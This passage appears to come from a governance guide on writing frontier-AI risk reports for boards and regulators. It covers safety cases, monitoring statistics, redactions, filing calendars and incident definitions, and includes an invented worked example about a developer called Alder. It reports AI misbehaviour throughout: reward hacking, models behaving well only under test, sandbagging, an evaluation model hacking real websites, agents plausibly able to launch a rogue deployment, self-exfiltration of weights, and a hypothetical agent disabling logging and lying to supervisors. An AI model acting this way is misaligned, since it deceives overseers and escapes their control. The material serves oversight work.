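|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue up to $500 million | One state | Private | Low | Same document for every reader | Board supplement on costs and options |
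| Revenue up to $500 million | States and EU | Private | Low or moderate | One confidential document for directors and the AI Office; public summary | Check the summary against the full text |
| Revenue above $500 million | California and New York | Private | Moderate | Linked versions from a short base report | Use the same internal-use text for both states where possible |
| Revenue above $500 million | States and EU | Private | High | Linked versions with restricted annexes | Record who can read each annex |
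| Revenue above $500 million | States and EU | Listed or preparing to list | High | Linked versions; separate securities filings | Check each filing against the base report |
| Large group with many businesses | States and EU | Listed | Any | Separate group board report; linked versions within the AI unit | Signed reconciliation before each board meeting |

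## Writing the base report

An error in the base report passes into every version made from it, so the writers should work in an order that catches mistakes early. They should first settle what would count as an acceptable risk, as the EU's Code requires. Ziosi and colleagues place such criteria in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone identifies or analyses a particular risk. The writers then fix the scope and the cut-off date, list the threats, gather evidence, judge the residual risk, state the strongest case against that judgement, record who disagrees, and set out the decision directors must make.

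### Scope, cut-off date and threats

The scope covers the models, who uses them and for what. It should include variants the company never releases. The report uses only evidence available by the cut-off date. Without a cut-off date, writers keep adding results, and nobody can tell later what the company knew when it reached its conclusion.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. The evidence runs largely to 20 August, when staff finished the main draft, though they made some edits afterwards (Anthropic, 2025). The company published the report on 28 October, almost ten weeks later. Anthropic now allows at most 30 days between the coverage date and publication, but even that may be too long. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that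 a month's delay would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems like quite a while. A board could get a one-page update on the day it meets, listing anything important that has happened since the coverage date.

The report should explain why it includes or omits each threat. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers only the subjects of the company's own capability thresholds, and thezvi finds it odd that cyberattacks are missing. The report also lists eight specific routes to disaster for misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend). A deeper objection is that a company can think hard about all eight and prepare for each, yet learn little about a ninth it did not think of. No list can fully answer this objection, but a report can at least include an estimate of the risk from unlisted threats, so that it does not imply the risk is zero.

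### An argument in numbered claims

Test results alone do not explain why a risk is acceptable. Engineers in other fields explain this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how safety cases spread from traditional safety-critical systems to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning. Some industries expect something close to proof, but Maheshwari and colleagues ask AI developers only for a full assessment of the evidence, with reasoning that readers can follow and dispute.

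*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses a common format of claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model could not sabotage its successor's training unnoticed. The evidence could be a test in which reviewers caught most of the faults that colleagues had planted in the code. The argument would explain why planted faults are a fair stand-in for real ones. Writers often leave out the argument. The paper also discusses "inability arguments", in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do the harm.

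The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3, which has four supporting subclaims, is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not discovered is very unlikely. The numbering lets critics specify which claims they dispute. thezvi accepts some, rejects others, and points out, as Anthropic acknowledges, that several would fail if Claim 1 were false. A base report should mark any claim that several others depend on, because directors with only an hour for the report should spend most of it on that claim.

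Tidy numbering can also make weak support look stronger than it is. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but found several subclaims weak without further analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A board deciding before release could not have had that evidence. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and concluded that the section did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

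### Means, motive and opportunity

The standard by Maheshwari and colleagues is the most detailed guide to what evidence to gather for internal use. It covers two threats, models misbehaving on their own and insiders (employees or contractors with access) misusing, stealing or tampering with them. A model or an insider could sabotage the company's research, cause a catastrophe directly, or copy a model's weights outside the company's control.

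For each threat, the writers examine means, motive and opportunity. Means are the skills needed to cause the harm, including the skill to do it covertly. Motive is the inclination to cause it. Opportunity is the chance to cause it undetected, given the company's access controls, monitoring and other safeguards.

| Factor | Model misbehaving on its own | Insider misusing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on general, software and AI-research tests; contribution to real research; ability to reason or act covertly | Tests of how much the model helps with weapons or hacking, compared with public models; resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards |
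| Motive | Tests that offer an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave; reward hacking; interpretability results; logs of misbehaviour | Background checks; security violations; numbers of staff flagged as a concern |
| Opportunity | Uses and permissions; monitoring and oversight; security tests; control evaluations | Numbers of people at each level of access; logging; barriers to unauthorised use; defences against manipulation and coercion |

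Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that passes its tests but does not work. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, used here to look for signs of deception. In a control evaluation, testers have a model try to defeat the company's safeguards and measure how often it succeeds.

A company can count the people who may use a model, retrain it or access its weights more easily than it can measure the model's real contribution to research. To measure that contribution, the standard suggests the share of engineering tasks the model can solve in the company's own codebase, or the computing power spent on experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. It also suggests staff surveys, but warns that question wording and the choice of respondents can distort the answers.

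Maheshwari and colleagues want misbehaviour logs to have a low bar for inclusion, so that a report contains possible warning signs as well as confirmed cases. An empty log is reassuring only if someone has been looking for misbehaviour. According to thezvi, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. The company found out only when it later searched its records because of the events at OpenAI.

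Arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm are the first to stop holding. A safety case that depends on a model being bad at hacking may be wrong within months, because developers keep making their models more capable. Arguments from opportunity last longer if the company keeps testing its controls, but they also weaken once a model outperforms people at software and security. Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, since a capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also the hardest factor to measure, because some models behave well only while they are being tested. It is therefore wise for developers to argue from all three factors, so that the case doesn't depend entirely on one that may fail.

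METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how quickly this can become urgent. METR used the same three factors to assess AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make one hard to shut down, but METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

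### When to report, and by what rules

Maheshwari and colleagues use three questions to decide when a report is needed. The first is whether the system is riskier than anything the developer has released. It may be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. Adding one tool or fixing a bug does not normally count. Under SB 53, however, a model above the computing threshold should get at least a brief report even if it is no riskier.

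Second, does the last safety case still hold? If means, motive or opportunity has increased, or an unexpected serious incident has occurred, the developer should send an update within 14 days. The update covers the whole case if it has been badly weakened, and otherwise only the factors that have changed. Third, have three months passed since the last report? A quarterly report catches risk that has built up gradually.

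The 14-day period suits a regulator better than a board, because a company could deploy a riskier model on the first day and not finish its new safety case until the fourteenth.

Under the standard, each report should also give the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusions. It should acknowledge uncertainty and bound it where possible, because false precision is worse than an honest range. When writers omit a listed kind of evidence, they should explain why it would be uninformative in their case, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Maheshwari and colleagues cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR explained that it had skipped certain sabotage tests because the model was not yet capable enough as an agent to need them.

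A technical annex should give the full method of every test so that another company or an auditor could repeat it. This includes the prompts, the scoring rules and the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Where a reporting format exists, such as STREAM for chemical and biological tests, writers should use it so that readers can compare companies.

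### What the standard leaves out

A base report needs to cover much that this standard omits. The standard applies only to internal use, so it leaves out criminals who misuse the public product, and it includes outside hackers only when they work with an insider. It also excludes honest failures, such as a model writing faulty code because the task was too hard for it. That exclusion looks risky after the Hugging Face incident. thezvi argues that most of the damage there was incidental, done by agents pursuing other ends, and that a definition based on intentional harm would miss much of it.

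Directors also need a different measure of risk. Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to argue that internal use adds no meaningful marginal risk compared with AI that is already public. If public models already help hackers a great deal, a new internal model could pass this test and still be dangerous. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. The base report should give both absolute and marginal risk, with absolute risk first, because the company is responsible for all the harm its model might do, not only the harm it adds to what competitors' models might do.

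The standard is not written for directors, so it has no place for the costs, budgets and rejected options that go into the board's supplement. The writers should still collect these when they gather the evidence, because the engineer who explains why a test was short usually also knows what a longer one would have cost.

### Judging the risk and recording dissent

Once the evidence is in, the writers estimate the residual risk of each threat and then of all of them together. Anthropic adds two useful requirements. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and it must disclose noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards differed from those it described last time. According to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that it had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors,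 and it downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. Writers should therefore check that a safeguard is switched on before they describe it as working.

A verdict reflects both the level of risk and the writers' confidence in it. In August, Anthropic's argument about misaligned models implied a very low risk, but the company rated the risk "low" to allow for increased uncertainty. thezvi agrees with this cautious rating, but a director who sees only the change from "very low" to "low" cannot tell whether the models became more dangerous or the company became less sure. The first calls for better safeguards and the second for better tests.

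The counterarguments should come from someone who did not write the report. In the August report, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the misalignment assessment. A review like this takes little effort and may find gaps, but it cannot replace a human critic in judging whether models like Claude are trustworthy.

Bowman and colleagues' pilot shows a good way to handle dissent. Anthropic published it with a signed internal review by two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and a separate review by METR. Some engineers won't want to sign, so the base report should also include unsigned objections and a reply to each.

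Outside reviews need a note on what the reviewer saw and who could change the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) opens with one. The review, done for METR, was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions. A director who reads only that "METR reviewed the assessment" would probably assume a more thorough review. METR also disclosed, for its study of four developers, that any company could have withdrawn silently and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

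The report ends with the decision sought, the date by which directors must make it, and the options still open on that date.

### A worked example

Alder, an invented developer, has revenue above $500 million and has signed the EU's Code. It began using a new model, A-4, internally on 11 January. Management wants to extend access from 300 staff to 900 on 1 March. The board meets on 16 February, and the base report's cut-off date is 5 February.

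The writers state the core finding once, in numbered lines, and tag each line with the legal item it helps to answer and the decision it informs. Three tags each stand for a pair of state provisions, one in SB 53 and one in the RAISE Act. "Summary" is the internal-use summary under sections 22757.12(d) and 1422.2. "Safeguard review" is the promised review of safeguards before extensive internal use, under sections 22757.12(a)(4) and 1421.1(d). "Internal-use plan" is the company's published approach to the risks of internal use, under sections 22757.12(a)(10) and 1421.1(j). The provisions behind the last two tags require Alder to describe its approach and follow it, so those tags mark lines that show whether it has done so. The European tags matter once Alder owes a Model Report for A-4.

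| Line of the finding | Legal item | Board decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 300 staff use A-4 for coding and research, in about 40,000 sessions a week. | Summary; Code Measure 7.1 | Whether to extend access |
| 2. A-4 completed 160 of 250 tasks from Alder's own codebase (64%). A-3, the best model Alder has released, completed 120 (48%). Alder's threshold for a new safety case is 60%. | Summary; Code Measure 7.3 and Appendix 1.3.1 | Whether safeguards designed for A-3 are still enough |
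| 3. A-4 took an unauthorised action in 5 of 400 tests, and A-3 in 2 of 400. None involved concealment. The numbers are too small to show that A-4 is worse. | Summary; Code Measure 7.3 | Whether to pay for more tests first |
| 4. The monitoring system flagged 184 of 200 planted unauthorised actions (92%). It also flags 1.5% of ordinary sessions, about 600 false alarms a week. Staff can review 400 alarms a week. | Internal-use plan; Code Measure 7.3 | Whether to hire reviewers or limit use |
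| 5. 22 people can use a variant with reduced safeguards. On 20 January, an audit found four more accounts, belonging to contractors whose projects had ended. Alder closed them that day but will not repair its automatic removal process until 12 March. | Internal-use plan; Code Measure 7.3 and Appendix 4.4 | Whether to suspend contractors' access until the repair |
| 6. The residual risk of serious sabotage through current use is low, with moderate confidence. This judgement does not cover use by 900 staff. | Summary; safeguard review; Code Measure 7.2 | Whether to accept the risk |
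| 7. The judgement no longer holds if detection falls below 90% or A-4 conceals an unauthorised action. | Code Measures 7.2 and 7.6 | When management must come back to the board |

Line 4 is the most important for the board. Although 92% of planted actions are flagged, staff can review only 400 of roughly 600 alarms, so a third go unread. If they choose alarms at random, a planted action has about a 61% chance of being flagged and then seen by a person (0.92 × 400/600). With 900 staff and three times as many sessions, false alarms would rise to about 1,800 a week and that chance would fall to about 20%. Reviewers who read the most suspicious alarms first would do better, but Alder has not measured by how much.

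The same arithmetic gives options that management had not proposed. If Alder limited access to 200 staff, false alarms would fall to about 400 a week and the reviewers could read them all. To cover 900 staff, it would need four and a half times its present review capacity. Alternatively, engineers believe they can reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.3% by the end of March, which would mean about 360 false alarms a week for 900 staff. But a system that raises fewer false alarms may also miss more real problems, so Alder would have to repeat the detection test before relying on it.

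The strongest counterargument to line 6 is that the testers planted only the kinds of misconduct they had thought of, so detection of real misconduct could be well below 92%. Alder's head of monitoring goes further, arguing in a written objection that access should drop to 200 staff immediately. Management replies that A-4 has shown no sign of concealment and that the cut would delay a product by a month. The objection and the reply go into the base report. The cost of the delay goes into the board's supplement, without a legal tag.

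### Strong and weak wording

Alder's writers could have worded line 4 as "A-4 operates under robust monitoring, which detects the great majority of unauthorised actions." Every word is defensible, but a director could not use the sentence. "Robust" gives no measurement, "the great majority" could mean 70% or 99%, and the sentence leaves out that a third of the alarms go unread.

A stronger version would be: "In January, the monitoring system flagged 184 of 200 planted unauthorised actions (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 95%), down from 97% in July. Each week it raises about 600 false alarms, and staff can review 400 alarms." A regulator can check these figures against the test records, and a director can ask why detection fell and what more reviewers would cost.

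A writer could evade the open security finding differently, by writing "An access issue was identified and remediated." That would be half true, since Alder closed the four accounts but has not repaired the process that should have closed them. The strong version states both facts and gives the date for the repair.

### Baselines, trends and thresholds

A precise number can be useless to a director without an earlier figure and a limit to compare it with. A director told only that 22 people can use the variant with reduced safeguards has no reason to approve or object. Suppose the report adds that the number was 14 in October and that Alder's own limit is 20. The director can then see that access has grown by more than half in a few months and has passed the limit, so management must either remove two people or justify the exception.

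A trend is worth following only if there is enough data behind it. The monitoring system detected 97% of planted actions in July, 95% in October and 92% in January, each time out of 200. Either drop alone could easily be due to chance, but the overall fall from 194 detections to 184 probably is not. Another five-point fall would take the rate below 90%, the threshold in line 7 for returning the matter to the board. Directors who saw only the January figure would have no warning of this.

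Indicators also become less useful as models improve. Webull reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests of automated research have begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer register improvements in its models. If a score stays at 98% for three reports in a row, readers may think the model is stable when the test has merely become too easy. The writers should state the highest score a test can usefully measure and replace the test before models reach it.

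A threshold has to be precise enough that two people with the same data would agree on whether the company has crossed it. Anthropic attempts this for automated research. One of its two triggers is a doubling of the usual rate of progress, plausibly caused at least in part by the automation. The policy defines doubling as achieving in one year what would normally take two. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate means multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9). Someone who thought it meant 18 (2 × 9) would conclude far too early that the company had crossed the threshold.

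Even so, careful readers can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive access to private data, agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. The base report should therefore give the level of risk and the status of the threshold on separate lines. A developer that promised to act when a threshold is crossed must still do so, even if it estimates that the risk is low.

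## Making the versions: redactions, approval and dates

Alder's base report is too long for its directors and too revealing to publish. The engineer and the lawyer who make the versions should cut text rather than rewrite it where possible, because a sentence copied from the base report keeps its figure, date and qualifications. Someone who worked on the evidence should check any new sentence, such as a plain summary for the public.

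Even a single document can be inconsistent. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The executive summary had rated the risk from misalignment as "low", while the body rated it "very low". This mistake overstated the risk, but a future one may understate it.

Two lines of Alder's finding are awkward to share. Line 4 reports that the monitoring system flags 92% of planted misconduct but a third of its alarms go unread. Line 5 reports four contractor accounts that Alder should have closed. If the figures still hold when each version is due, Alder could handle these lines in each version as follows.

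| Version | Line 4: monitoring | Line 5: access |
|---|---|---|
| Board | All figures, the options and their costs | All figures, Alder's own limit and the repair date; technical detail on request |
| Model Report for the AI Office | All figures, test methods and limitations | All figures, with a confidential annex on security |
| Internal-use summary for the states | Detection rate, share of alarms that staff read, conclusion | Number of accounts and date of repair |
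| Public | Detection rate and a warning that staff cannot read every alarm; exact capacity removed and marked | A statement that an audit found improper access; details of the removal process withheld and marked |

The public version of line 4 is the hardest to write. If Alder published the 92% but left out the unread alarms, every statement would be true, but readers would overestimate what the monitoring achieves. Alder can withhold the number of alarms staff read each week, since an insider could use it to work out how to overwhelm the staff, but it still has to admit that some alarms go unread. In general, if removing a detail would change a reader's view of the risk, the writers have to put something in its place.

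### What a developer may leave out

The AI Office gets the fullest text. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) lets a signatory redact its Model Report only where national security laws require it, not to protect trade secrets (Measure 7.7). When a signatory publishes a summary, it may remove "sensitive commercial information" and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and it does not have to mark the gaps (Measure 10.2).

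California is stricter about published documents. Under SB 53 (text on Public.Law), a developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The New York State Senate's text has the same rule.

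A developer cannot lawfully redact a test result just because it looks bad, or assume that a summary prepared for Europe will meet California's rule. The price a customer has agreed to pay, for example, may be commercially sensitive without being a trade secret. The Code also permits some unmarked omissions that would break the state rule. The simplest course is to apply the state rule to every public version.

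Neither state act specifies when the five years begin. The Code requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. A developer would satisfy both acts and the Code by keeping each base report for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and at least five years after last publishing anything based on the report.

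A weakness of the marking rule is that it applies only to text a developer has written and then removed. Both states require only summaries of risk assessments in a transparency report, so a developer can leave an awkward result out of the summary without having to mark the omission. The ban on misleading statements limits this, but someone who reads only the summary would not know there was anything to complain about.

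The redaction rule does not cover the internal-use summaries, because developers send these to the states without publishing them. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes a confidential channel for submitting the summaries on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

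Both states exempt the summaries from public records requests, and New York's exemption still applies if its office shares a summary with another government body. The office may consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing one, but it doesn't have to. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality, governs how the AI Office handles what signatories send it. All these protections apply to what authorities do with a filing and don't entitle the developer to send less.

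### Anthropic's marked redactions and outside reviewers

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic discloses the existence of each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be "very high-level". Its grounds for redaction are broader than those in the state laws and include contractual obligations to third parties and "other confidential business information". Anthropic might therefore have to leave a passage in a transparency report even though it could properly redact the same passage from a Risk Report.

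The 200 or more employees who receive the complete report are a check on these redactions. They can compare it with the public version and, according to the policy, can object if that version leaves out too much.

Outside review is compulsory only when a report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research. Its public version must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that it lacks information a reasonable outside safety researcher would think important, so that someone who read only that version could not tell whether to agree with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, so the directors can do so even if both executives disagree.

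But if the company has not concluded that a model is highly capable, its report needs no outside review, however much is redacted. A report on a model that greatly helps with biological weapons could therefore lack its most important pages without being reviewed. The Trust can fill this gap by requesting a review, public or private, of all or part of any Risk Report. The policy does not give the board this power, although a board could presumably order a review under its ordinary authority.

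Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The company consults the board on the choice of reviewers and needs the Trust's approval. Reviewers see everything except what the law forbids the company to share or what the company must withhold to protect its legal rights. The company may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. Reviewers also judge whether the redactions are justified and whether any redacted passage matters to their disagreements with the report.

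The timing is less helpful to directors, who may have to consider a report weeks before they can read an outsider's opinion of it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic plans to work toward finishing the review before the board and the Trust see the report, and may require this later. That order would clearly be better for any release that directors have to approve.

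### The annex on insiders and model weights

A report that describes who can reach a model's weights, how the company monitors them and how it vets its staff would help a dishonest employee at least as much as a regulator. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore recommend putting this material in a separate confidential annex. They compare it to reports on penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems. Companies rarely publish those reports. Evidence about models misbehaving on their own stays in the main report because it is easier to summarise for the public.

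The Code does not use this division. Its Appendix 4.4 covers people and models together, so a model that copies its own weights out of the company counts as an insider threat. A signatory therefore has to draw its answer from both the main report and the annex. The Code's definition also gives senior management as an example of a possible insider, which is a good reason not to give executives access to the annex because of their rank alone.

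The AI Office must receive a description of every security measure, so it gets the annex too, but the writers can still limit the detail. For example, the Code requires a signatory to keep a register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights. The Model Report has to describe this safeguard, but the reporting measures don't require the signatory to attach the register.

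Directors should be able to read whatever the regulator reads. They oversee the company that runs the risk, and they cannot question management about a weakness that has been disclosed only to the AI Office. For security, the company should let them read the annex without sending them copies. Directors travel, sit on other boards and may read company papers on their own devices, so a spy might find them easier targets than the safety team.

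A developer could set aside a room where directors read the annex on a computer with no network connection, with a security engineer there to answer questions. Directors who live far away could use a similar room at another of the developer's offices. The developer would log who read which version and when. The board's minutes would record that directors had read the annex but would not repeat its contents.

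A few exceptions make sense. A director with ties to a competitor might have to be excluded, but the other directors should decide this and record the decision, because management could otherwise use secrecy to exclude a critic. National security law may also bar some directors from reading certain passages. Conversely, an American law could let directors read a passage that the developer may not send to the AI Office.

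### Approval before filing

Under the Code, a Model Report or an update counts as "confirmed" once it has "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". The signatory must give the AI Office access to an update within five business days of confirmation. The first report on a model is due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory may send a report or an update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, the signatory must send an interim report without delay, covering its reasons for proceeding and any changes in the wider risk landscape. The AI Office could therefore receive the detailed test results three weeks after the model reaches customers.

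Each developer writes its own governance procedures, so it decides whether board approval is among those "required". If it is, the five days begin only after directors approve the update. If two executives can approve a report alone, as they usually can with Anthropic's Risk Reports, the five days could begin before any director has seen it. Even if the developer has promised to inform the board "promptly", the AI Office could read the report before the board does.

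Requiring the board's approval could also cause delay if the next meeting is months away. The Code requires signatories to complete updates within a reasonable time, and the board's meeting schedule would be a weak excuse for taking longer. A small committee that could approve urgent updates between meetings would solve the problem, as long as every director gets the text at the same time.

A sensible order for Alder is for internal critics to comment first, and for their comments to go to the chief risk officer with the base report. Once the chief risk officer has signed the report, directors receive it with the draft versions and a one-page list of what each version leaves out. If a figure changes after the directors vote, the chief risk officer approves the correction, and the matter returns to the board if the change affects the verdict. Alder files and publishes only after these steps.

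If Alder does this in the wrong order, it might release A-4 and file its Model Report on 3 May, then show the report to directors on 12 May. The directors may decide that monitoring with so many unread alarms is not good enough. By then, Alder has given the AI Office a detailed argument that the risk is acceptable, and customers have begun to build products on the model. Directors can still restrict or withdraw it, but doing so would be much more disruptive than in April, and Alder would probably have to update a report that is nine days old. A Model Report must also describe how the developer decided to proceed, so if Alder's was honest, the AI Office would already know that the directors took no part in the decision.

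When directors read a report late, errors also come to light in public. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April. Three days later, the company amended it to clarify that red teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. A director with no technical training could have asked before publication which parts the testers had attacked.

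### A calendar for 2027

The calendar of Alder's 2027 filings shows how the intervals fit together. It assumes that Alder starts using A-4 internally on 11 January and releases it on 3 May, and that both states count their three-month periods from 1 January. The last column applies Alder's own rule that directors get every risk document two weeks before it is due or the use it concerns begins.

| Date | What is due | Reader | Directors have it by |
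|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Framework and disclosure statement under the RAISE Act | Public; New York's office | 18 December 2026 (framework) |
| 25 January | Safety case within 14 days of riskier internal use (voluntary) | Regulators | 28 December 2026 |
| 31 March | First internal-use summary of the year | California; New York | 17 March |
| 19 April | Last day to confirm the European Framework, two weeks before release | AI Office, within five business days of confirmation | 5 April |
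| 3 May | Transparency report; Model Report | Public; AI Office | 19 April |
| 30 June | Second internal-use summary | California; New York | 16 June |
| 30 September | Third internal-use summary | California; New York | 16 September |
| 3 November | Six-month update of the Model Report, if A-4 is still among Alder's most capable models | AI Office | 20 October |
| 31 December | Fourth internal-use summary; yearly review of the state frameworks | California; New York; public if the framework changes | 17 December |

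SB 53 requires a quarterly report of employees' concerns. Alder can send this report to directors with the papers for each internal-use summary, so they can check whether any concern contradicts what the company is about to tell the states.

If Alder also copied Anthropic's limit of 30 days between a report's coverage date and its publication, two weeks of reading time would leave the writers about 16 days to finish, review and sign each report. They could manage this for a quarterly update that mostly repeats an earlier argument. For a new model, they would need to start drafting well before the coverage date and leave gaps for the last results.

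Alder could merge the March summary with the May reports only if New York's office agreed to the change of schedule. The office would have good reason to refuse, because the March summary is the only report on A-4's risks that the state laws require Alder to file before the model's release.

Some dates depend on events. If Alder gives A-4 new tools in August that materially change what it can do, it must finish updating the Model Report before making the tools available. On a natural reading, the six months would then restart from that update. If Alder materially changes a state framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Incidents have separate deadlines, some as short as a day.

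### When a report on Mythos Preview would have arrived

A calendar like this works only if each report is due while someone can still use it. Claude Mythos Preview is a test case. Maheshwari and colleagues establish from Anthropic's own documents that the company began using an early version internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Because of the model's large increase in capabilities, Anthropic gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity instead of making it generally available.

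The table applies each schedule to those dates, including rules that did not yet exist.

| Schedule | Date | Days after internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| Update within 14 days, as Maheshwari and colleagues recommend | 10 March | 14 |
| Analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier (Anthropic's current policy) | 26 March, if the company made the finding on the first day | 30 |
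| State internal-use summary, counted from 1 January | 31 March | 35 |
| Transparency report | 7 April, or earlier if partners' access counted as deployment | 42 or fewer |
| Model Report, if the limited release placed the model on the market | 7 April, or earlier if partners had access | 42 or fewer |
| Model Report with the longest permitted delay after 7 April | 28 April | 63 |
| State internal-use summary, counted from 24 February | 24 May | 89 |
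| Anthropic's next Risk Report, three to six months after February's | Late May to late August | About 90 to 180 |

The voluntary 14-day rule would have given regulators four weeks with the report before the public heard of the model. The state summary would have arrived either a week before the announcement or nearly seven weeks after it, depending only on when the developer started counting. The earlier summary could have left out Mythos Preview unless Anthropic had already assessed the catastrophic risk from using it internally. No summary was due in New York because the RAISE Act was not yet in force.

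Anthropic did carry out a check at the right time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting the model work more widely as an agent internally. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, the review included checks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). But Anthropic's current policy does not require it to show directors the results of such a review before internal use begins.

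The timing of the Risk Reports was particularly unlucky. Anthropic lists version 3.0 of its policy, which introduced these reports, as taking effect on 24 February, the day internal use began. A model that arrives just after one report is not covered until the next, almost a full interval later, unless a separate rule requires an earlier analysis. The Trust could not have requested an outside review either, because it gained that power on 29 April, 22 days after the announcement.

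Under one such rule, when Anthropic released a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the new model affected the report's analysis. A critic's post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the discussion was late, since partners had access to Mythos well before 7 April. The argument depends on whether giving a model to a few partners counts as releasing it.

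SB 53 raises a similar question, because it does not count access given mainly for testing as deployment. A partner that uses a model to find flaws in its own software is probably using the model more than testing it, so the transparency report could be due on the day the first partner gets access. Alder should record when any outsider first gets access to A-4 and for what purpose, and should finish the board's review before that day, even if the public launch is weeks away.

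## Reporting an incident to directors and authorities

Alder's calendar gives directors two weeks with each report before anyone outside reads it. If somebody may have stolen a model overnight, there is no time for that. The first notice to an authority could be due within a day, while engineers are still working out what happened. Management then has to brief directors and regulators on facts that keep changing, and the two accounts can differ within days even if everyone is honest.

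### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

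A developer whose weights have been stolen therefore doesn't have to report the theft to California until someone is hurt. This is odd, because a warning about a stolen model is most useful before the thief uses it. The act's whistleblower provisions use a separate, wider definition that also covers thefts that damage only property. New York's amended act follows California's definitions closely, so it presumably doesn't require developers to report a theft before someone is hurt either.

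Under the EU's Code, a "serious incident" expressly includes the theft of weights, whether a person takes them or the model copies itself out, even if nobody is hurt. The term also covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A signatory must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model directly or indirectly led to one of these events.

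Most near misses do not have to be reported as incidents under either system. The Code does not require a separate incident report for a near miss, though a near miss can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report, and data on near misses belongs in the analysis of what caused a serious incident. California's rule on deception covers one kind of near miss. Suppose an agent doing ordinary work switches off a logging tool, tells its supervisors the tool is running, and is caught before it does any damage. California might require a report if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the Code probably would not.

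### Deadlines and what starts them

| Authority | Event | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
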